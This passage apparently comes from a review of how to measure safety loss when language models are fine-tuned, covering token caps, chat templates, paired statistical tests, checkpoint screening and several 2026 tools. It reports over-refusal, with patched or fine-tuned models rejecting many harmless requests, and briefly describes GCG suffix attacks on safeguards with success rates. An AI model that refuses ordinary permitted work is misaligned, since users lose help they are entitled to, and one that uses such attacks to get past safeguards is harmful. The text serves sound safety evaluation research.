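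There are other ways to estimate rare behaviour. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) looked for rare inputs that make small transformer models produce a given output. Importance sampling and a method that extrapolates from the models' internal activations were more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach, which estimates how likely each query in a small test set is to produce a harmful response, then uses the extreme values to forecast the risk across many more queries.

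### Where the response stops

Most evaluators cap the number of tokens in a response. A low cap saves computation, but it can create a false regression or hide a real one. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions for 20% of requests, always after a 150-token warning, and fine-tuning removes only the warning. With a cap of 128 tokens, the harmful-response rate appears to rise from 0% to 20%. If fine-tuning instead teaches the model to refuse briefly and add the instructions later, the same cap could cut off the instructions and hide the regression.

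An early paper, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), found that the number of generated tokens could change attack success rates by up to 30% when the grader only searched for set phrases. Earlier papers had capped responses at different lengths, so their results were not comparable. HarmBench set the cap at 512 tokens and replaced phrase matching with classifiers that depended less on length. Beyer and colleagues say the field still has no common standard. They recommend grading the full response, up to the model's end marker, because that is what a user would normally see.

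Longer responses can also be less safe in themselves. *TrustLDM* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in a block of text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. With plain requests, the harmful-response rate rose from about 1% at lengths of 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024. With added text designed to weaken the models' safeguards, the rate peaked at a shorter length and then dropped, largely because the longest responses were repetitive or meaningless. The length setting determines how much text a diffusion model fills in, so these results may not apply to models that stop when they produce an end marker.

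A cap on response length can badly distort a score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K mathematics problems under different caps. Raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens reduced the share of unfinished responses from 59% to 0.2% and increased accuracy from 52% to 93%. The effect on a harmful-response rate is probably smaller, because a safety grader may still recognise harm or refusal in an incomplete response. But fine-tuning often changes response length, and if a cap cuts off half of one model's responses and none of the other's, the comparison between them is unreliable.

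An evaluator can estimate the effect from the share of unfinished responses. If $r$ is that share, and $h_{\text{cut}}$ and $h_{\text{full}}$ are the harmful-response rates for unfinished and complete responses, the overall rate differs from $h_{\text{full}}$ by

$$r\,(h_{\text{cut}}-h_{\text{full}})$$

With 10% of responses unfinished and a 20-point gap between the rates, the difference is 2 points. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the same two quantities for pass rates and flags results where the product reaches 4 points. The paper treats this product as an upper bound, which holds only if the unfinished responses would resemble the complete ones once finished. Without that assumption, the error could be as large as $r$, the share of unfinished responses, because the grader might be wrong about every one of them.

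### The text around the request

The software around a chat model wraps every request in a chat template, markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and often adds a system prompt. Qi and colleagues found that the system prompt alone can shift GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate by a few points.

Attacked prompts can be much more sensitive. Beyer and colleagues applied GCG to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several reasonable setups. GCG automatically searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model will comply.

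| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | 77% |
| Default template in the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Meta's template, with weights stored at 8-bit precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The search ran separately in each setup and counted a success at any step, so these differences include how easily the search found a working string. They are not estimates of how a template affects ordinary requests. Even so, testing two models in different setups could produce an apparent regression as large as many real ones. For example, a company might test the original model at 8-bit precision with its default template, and the fine-tuned model at full precision with the template from the training software.

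### Comparing the same prompts before and after

Even when the settings match, the evaluator has to decide whether a difference could be due to chance. Safety test sets commonly contain only 100 to 500 prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues, so the margins of error are wide. If a model gives harmful responses to 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its harmful response rate is 42% to 58%.

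A before-and-after comparison can be more precise because both models answer the same prompts. For example, a model might give 44 harmful responses to 440 prompts before fine-tuning and 62 after.

| | Harmful after | Safe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful before | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Safe before | 30 | 366 | 396 |
| Total | 62 | 378 | 440 |

The rate rises from 10.0% to 14.1%, a regression of 4.1 points. Treating the two sets of responses as independent samples, with $\bar p=106/880$ as the combined rate, gives

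$$z=\frac{0.141-0.100}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{440}+\frac{1}{440}\right)}}\approx1.9$$

A common rule requires $z$ to be at least 1.96, so the evaluator would conclude that the change could be chance. But the responses are not independent, because 32 prompts produced harm both times and 366 were safe both times. McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose label changed. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, so with $b$ newly harmful and $c$ newly safe prompts,

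$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{30-12}{\sqrt{42}}\approx2.8$$

An exact version of the test gives a probability of about 0.8% for a split at least this uneven. The 95% confidence interval for the regression is about 1.2 to 7.0 points, or −0.2 to 8.4 if the evaluator ignores the pairing.

Pairing helps because similar models tend to fail on the same prompts. If 60 prompts had become harmful and 42 had become safe, the totals would still be 44 and 62, but $z$ would be only 1.8. An evaluator therefore needs the label for each prompt and can't run the paired test if a paper reports only two percentages.

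*SafeStart* (2026) uses this method to test whether a technique for running models with less computation makes them less safe. It compares greedy responses to 472 harmful requests with and without the technique. The main analysis has 21 tests, one for each combination of seven models and three ways of phrasing the requests, and adjusts the significance threshold for the number of tests. Without an adjustment, 20 independent tests of unchanged models would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time at the usual 5% threshold.

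*SafeStart* sets a separate standard for concluding that nothing important changed. The whole 90% confidence interval must lie within 3 points of zero. With 10 newly harmful and 8 newly safe responses on 440 prompts, the interval runs from about −1.1 to 2.0 points and meets this standard. With 3 newly harmful and 2 newly safe responses on 100 prompts, it runs from about −2.7 to 4.7 points, so this smaller test doesn't detect a regression but can't rule out one larger than 3 points either.

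### Prompts, samples and training seeds

McNemar's test addresses the choice of prompts, but it says nothing about how another training run would have turned out. Prompts, sampled responses and training seeds are separate sources of variation, and collecting more of one does little about the others. If the average regression varies between seeds with variance $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$, the regression varies between prompts with variance $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2$, and responses to a single prompt vary with variance $\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2$, the variance of the measured regression is approximately

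$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{SNK}$$

for $S$ training runs, $N$ prompts and $K$ responses per prompt from each fine-tuned model. This leaves out noise in the original model's score and any tendency for different seeds to affect different prompts.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the variation due to questions from the variation due to sampled answers, across many pairs of models on tests of ability. In paired comparisons, the sampled answers usually contributed more variation than the questions, so averaging several answers per question made the tests much more sensitive. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference fell from 11 points to between 2 and 4 when the comparison used both pairing and averaging. The gain may be smaller in safety tests,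 where a model refuses many prompts almost every time.

Averaging more responses per prompt does not reduce the variation between training seeds. Suppose the standard deviations are 3 points between seeds, 25 points between prompts and 30 points between responses to one prompt. With one training run and one response to each of 440 prompts, the measured regression has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Ten responses per prompt reduce it only to 3.3. Five training runs with one response per prompt reduce it to 1.9 with half as many responses in total, but this requires four more training runs.

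Extra training runs are worthwhile when a conclusion has to hold for more than one checkpoint. A researcher who claims that a dataset or training method causes a regression needs several seeds, and so does a company that retrains its chatbot every month and wants to rely on an old test result. A company that only wants to know whether one checkpoint is less safe than the original can ignore the variation between seeds, because it will deploy only that checkpoint. It still needs enough prompts to represent what its users will ask, and enough sampled responses to represent what they will receive.

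## Which measurement should decide whether a fine-tuned model is released?

The company with the school chatbot should base its release decision on complete responses, because those are what students will read. A token-level score is more useful earlier, when the company has thousands of training examples or dozens of checkpoints to sort and can't grade responses for all of them. How much it can rely on the score depends on the decision and on how serious a mistake would be.

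### What each decision needs

To catch problems early in a training run, the company can compute a first-token score on a few hundred harmful prompts every few dozen steps. The score can fall long before any greedy response changes. A sharp fall is a good reason to pause and grade some responses, and a false alarm does little harm. The score is weaker evidence about which checkpoint to keep. In the experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the early loss of safety was usually temporary, while task accuracy was generally highest at the last checkpoint, the one developers would most likely release. An early warning could therefore be correct but irrelevant to the released model.

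Filtering training data requires a score for every example. Fine-tuning a separate model on each of 10,000 examples and grading its responses is impractical, so the scores have to come from a shortcut. Checking whether the filter worked still requires complete responses. *DataShield* (2026), which filters harmless datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly to remove examples that weaken safety, evaluates its filter this way. It tests two Llama models and one Qwen model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and uses Llama Guard 3 to label their responses to harmful requests from three benchmarks.

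The original model's reaction to a prompt is a poor basis for filtering training data. In their study of safety offset learning, Wang and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the prompts in nine harmless training sets, then fine-tuned a copy on each set. The refusal rate before training barely predicted the damage afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.10. For example, the original model refused 91% of the prompts in one set and 94% in another. After training on the first, the model answered 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, without a refusal phrase, compared with 5% after training on the second. There was only one training run per set, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 69% and 5% is very large. A filter should instead estimate how training on an example changes the model, as GradShield's gradient product does.

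Researchers comparing defences can use a token-level score to discard settings that clearly fail. They need complete responses for the final comparison, because a defence may act directly on the tokens being scored and leave the rest of the response unsafe. They also need to evaluate every defence the same way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the papers introducing SafeLoRA and a similar method, SaLoRA, fine-tuned different layers with different learning rates and used different harmful questions and graders. The results published in those two papers therefore can't show which method is safer.

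Token-level scores are most useful for explaining a mechanism, where a researcher may need to test thousands of small changes to a network. They are sufficient for identifying which component raises the logit of "I", but showing that the component controls refusal also requires generated responses. Arditi and colleagues used the two measurements in this way.

To decide whether to release a model, the company needs to know how often users will receive harmful answers. A refusal-token score doesn't cover the response after its opening, so a good score cannot justify a release. If the company has other checkpoints to choose from, it can reasonably reject one for a very bad score, because wasting a usable checkpoint is less serious than exposing students to harm.

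### What the shortcut saves

Suppose the company tests one checkpoint on the 1,840 requests that Vishnubhotla and colleagues assembled, samples five responses to each, and caps them at 512 tokens. The number of generated tokens is at most

$$1{,}840\times5\times512=4{,}710{,}400$$

The network runs once for each of these tokens. A first-token score needs only 1,840 runs, one per prompt, or 2,560 times fewer.

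That ratio exaggerates the saving, because a run over a whole prompt takes more computation than a run that adds one token. If the prompts average 50 tokens, the first-token score processes 92,000 tokens and the full evaluation processes up to 4.8 million, about 52 times as many. Many responses will also end before the cap. If nine tenths of them are 40-token refusals and the rest reach 512 tokens, the model generates only about 0.8 million tokens. But the full evaluation also needs a grader to read 9,200 responses and people to check some of its labels.

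On hardware that generates 2,000 tokens a second, the 4.7 million tokens for one checkpoint take about 40 minutes. The same evaluation would take about 11 days for 400 checkpoints, the number in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment. Saving time is therefore a good reason to use a shortcut when there are many checkpoints, but a weak reason to use one for the checkpoint that the company is about to release.

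### Screening first, then grading

A company can use both methods in two stages, screening with the score and then grading responses:

1. Compute the token-level score for the original model and every checkpoint on the same prompts, with a rejection threshold chosen in advance.
2. Generate and grade complete responses from the checkpoints that pass, the original model, and a random sample of the rejected checkpoints.
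3. Test whether changes in the score predict changes in the harmful-response rate.
4. Repeat the test whenever the base model or the output format changes.

Researchers have used these steps separately, but the procedure as a whole is a proposal, and its error rates are unknown.

Suppose the company has 40 checkpoints and 10 pass the screen. It grades those 10, the original model, and 6 of the 30 rejected checkpoints. These 17 evaluations generate at most 80 million tokens, compared with 193 million for grading all 40 checkpoints and the original.

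The company counts an increase of more than 5 points in the harmful-response rate as a regression. It finds regressions in 2 of the 10 checkpoints that passed and 5 of the 6 rejected ones that it graded. Each of those 6 represents 5 rejected checkpoints, so about 25 of the 30 have probably regressed. The screen therefore caught roughly 25 of 27 regressions and rejected about 5 acceptable checkpoints. These are rough estimates because the sample is small. Without weighting the sample, the company would calculate that the screen caught only 5 of 7 regressions.

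The 2 unsafe checkpoints that passed never reach students, because the company grades every candidate before release. The sample of rejected checkpoints lets the company find out whether it is also rejecting acceptable models. Without that sample, the company would be testing the score only on checkpoints with similar, fairly high values, where even a useful score might show little correlation with harm. The sample should come from several training runs, since consecutive checkpoints from one run tend to be similar.

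The test in step 3 has to compare changes between models, because a high AUROC on the original model is not enough. The company should also retest its chosen checkpoint on new prompts, since the lowest of ten measured harmful-response rates is probably low partly by chance.

Step 4 is necessary because a score may depend on how a particular model usually responds. A company might validate the probability of "I" on a Llama chatbot that writes paragraphs. That validation no longer applies if the company switches to a model that reasons before answering, or starts training the chatbot to give one-letter quiz answers.

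### When the two measures agree or disagree

If refusal openings become rarer and harmful responses become more common, the model has probably become less safe. But both measures can be wrong at once, as with the one-letter replies from models fine-tuned on quizzes. The company should therefore read a sample of the responses that the grader newly labels harmful. If they are coherent and actually harmful, it should withhold the checkpoint and look for the cause in the training data or settings.

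When neither measure gets worse, the model may have stayed safe, or the test may have been too weak to detect a regression. A paired confidence interval shows how large a regression the test could have missed. The company should then test the model on requests its own users are likely to make. General test sets may contain few of the questions that worry a school most, such as a student asking how to hide an eating disorder.

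When the refusal-token score worsens but harm does not increase, the cause is often harmless. The model may have started to refuse with "Unfortunately", give safe general answers, or reply in a new format. The lower score can also be an early warning, if refusals have become less probable but greedy decoding still selects them. The company should read the openings of some responses, then sample several responses per prompt at the temperature its product uses. If the sampled responses are still safe, it can release the checkpoint, but it should revise its list of refusal openings before using the score again.

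An increase in harm with no change in the refusal-token score is more serious, because a company that relied on the score would have released the model. The model may open with a refusal and then comply, or it may give more harmful answers to requests that it never refused. The increase could also be due to grader error or chance. People should read the responses whose labels changed, reviewing those that open with a refusal separately from those that don't. If the increase is real, the company should block the checkpoint and stop using that score to screen similar models.

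### SafeTune's average refusal rate

Current tools for checking fine-tuned models already base release decisions on complete responses, but their metrics also have gaps. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTune, a software library that measures how much refusal a model has lost, applies a repair and measures again. A "promotion gate" then releases the repaired model only if it meets set safety thresholds.

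The main metric is the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts:

$$\overline{RR}=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{b=1}^{7}RR_b$$

The sets contain between 200 and 1,290 prompts but count equally in the average, so one prompt in the smallest set affects it more than six times as much as one in the largest. Grading also differs between sets. Responses to AdvBench are checked against a list of refusal openings, while classifiers or general language models grade responses to the other sets. Seth and colleagues also measure ability on the fine-tuning task, and found that one repair reduced a model's accuracy on school mathematics to zero.

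Fine-tuning four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data lowered the average refusal rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. Training on code lowered it by 64.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B but by only 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's. The average can also hide large differences between benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. Some of this gap may come from AdvBench's simpler grader.

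A refusal rate also doesn't measure how harmful the answers are, and a model can score perfectly by refusing everything. One repair raised the code-trained Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, above the original model's 78.1%. That could mean excellent safety or indiscriminate refusal. SafeTune therefore includes a separate test of 1,320 harmless prompts that sound alarming, and Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher average refusal rate alone as certification. All of their comparisons use greedy decoding and a single seed.

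Their finance example shows what general prompts can miss. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk.

| Stage | Refuses general harmful requests | Refuses unfair-lending requests | Cites protected traits such as sex or religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| Repaired | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% |

A release test based on general refusals would have shown only a 4-point regression after fine-tuning, and the repaired model would have scored as safer than the original. But the repaired model justified decisions by protected traits more often than the original did. The lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the lending test may have used only 24 prompts. If so, the drop in refusals from 8.3% to zero is a difference of only two responses, but the rise in biased justifications from 16 responses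 to 23 is harder to dismiss.

### Deploy, block or patch

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, consider an organisation that downloads a model someone else has fine-tuned and must decide whether to deploy it, block it or patch it first. Their patch needs no training. They extract a safety direction $v$ from the original model, much as Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction, and then change selected weight matrices in the fine-tuned model:

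$$W'=W+\lambda\,v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, the component of each matrix's output along $v$ becomes 20% larger. An organisation can extract the direction once and use it on every model fine-tuned from the same original.

The evaluation uses 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks and sets aside about 40% of the prompts for the reported scores. The four scores measure resistance to harmful requests, resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests, and general ability. The table shows two of these scores, averaged over the fine-tuned models in each group; higher is better.

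| Original model | Safety: original | Safety: fine-tuned | Safety: patched | Harmless requests accepted: original | Harmless requests accepted: fine-tuned | Harmless requests accepted: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
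| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B models scored no worse on safety than the original, and the patch raised their scores. But their acceptance rate for harmless requests was 20 points lower than the original's, and it fell slightly further after the patch. A company that checked only for harm could release a chatbot that refuses many ordinary questions. The averages come from a small, hand-picked set of public models, some of which their makers had deliberately made less safe, so they don't show how often fine-tuning causes damage in general.

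Even the original models have surprisingly low acceptance rates, partly because the harmless test requests often resemble dangerous ones. Han and Takahashi also gave every model the same system prompt, with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests. A company that uses a different system prompt can't assume it would get the same results.

Labelling is a bigger weakness. Three language models judged each response, and the majority label counted. Across 275,966 items, the judges were unanimous only 22.4% of the time, and less often on open-ended safety prompts than on multiple-choice questions. If three judges each tossed a coin between two labels, they would agree 25% of the time. Han and Takahashi tried other ways of labelling the same responses, which changed the patch's effect on safety considerably:

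| Original model | Majority of three judges | Safe if any judge says so | Refusal phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +26.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +23.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +0.8 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +2.1 | +13.3 |

Relying on a single judge could even turn the gain into a loss for the groups of small models. Some majority labels also conflict with how the response begins. One response labelled as compliance began with an apology and a refusal, while others labelled as refusals began by describing an attack. The full text may justify some of these labels, but there were no human labels to check them against. On the safety prompts, the judges chose only between refusal and compliance, so the score does not distinguish mildly harmful answers from severe ones. The evaluation also did not include attacks that adapt to the patched model.

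Han and Takahashi also tested an internal measurement as a shortcut, but rejected it as a basis for deployment. They measured the similarity between each fine-tuned model's refusal direction and the original's, where 1 means the same direction. A programming model based on Qwen3-1.7B had a similarity of 0.97, but its average over the four scores was 13.8 points lower than the original's. Across 12 small models, similarity had a rank correlation of only about −0.23 with the drop in average score.

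For releases where mistakes would be serious, they recommend measuring at least safety, and preferably all four scores, with and without the patch. This is sensible because the patch lowered the overall average for three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models. They leave the threshold for blocking a model to the organisation. The judges disagreed often enough that an organisation should have people check its models' responses before it sets a threshold of a few points.

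### What to report

Another team can compare its regression with a published one only if the report states:

- the original model, the fine-tuning data and method, the number of training seeds, and how the researchers chose the checkpoint
- the test prompts, how many came from each source, and how the average weights them
- the system prompt, chat template, numerical precision, temperature, number of samples per prompt, token cap and share of unfinished responses
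- whether the result measures refusal, compliance or harm, and how it counts incoherent responses
- the grader, its instructions and cut-off, and its error rates on responses from the fine-tuned model
- the rates before and after fine-tuning, with the number of prompts whose label changed in each direction
- the change in task accuracy and in refusals of harmless requests
- for a token-level score, the exact tokens or answers, their position, the formula, and how well changes in the score predicted changes in graded responses
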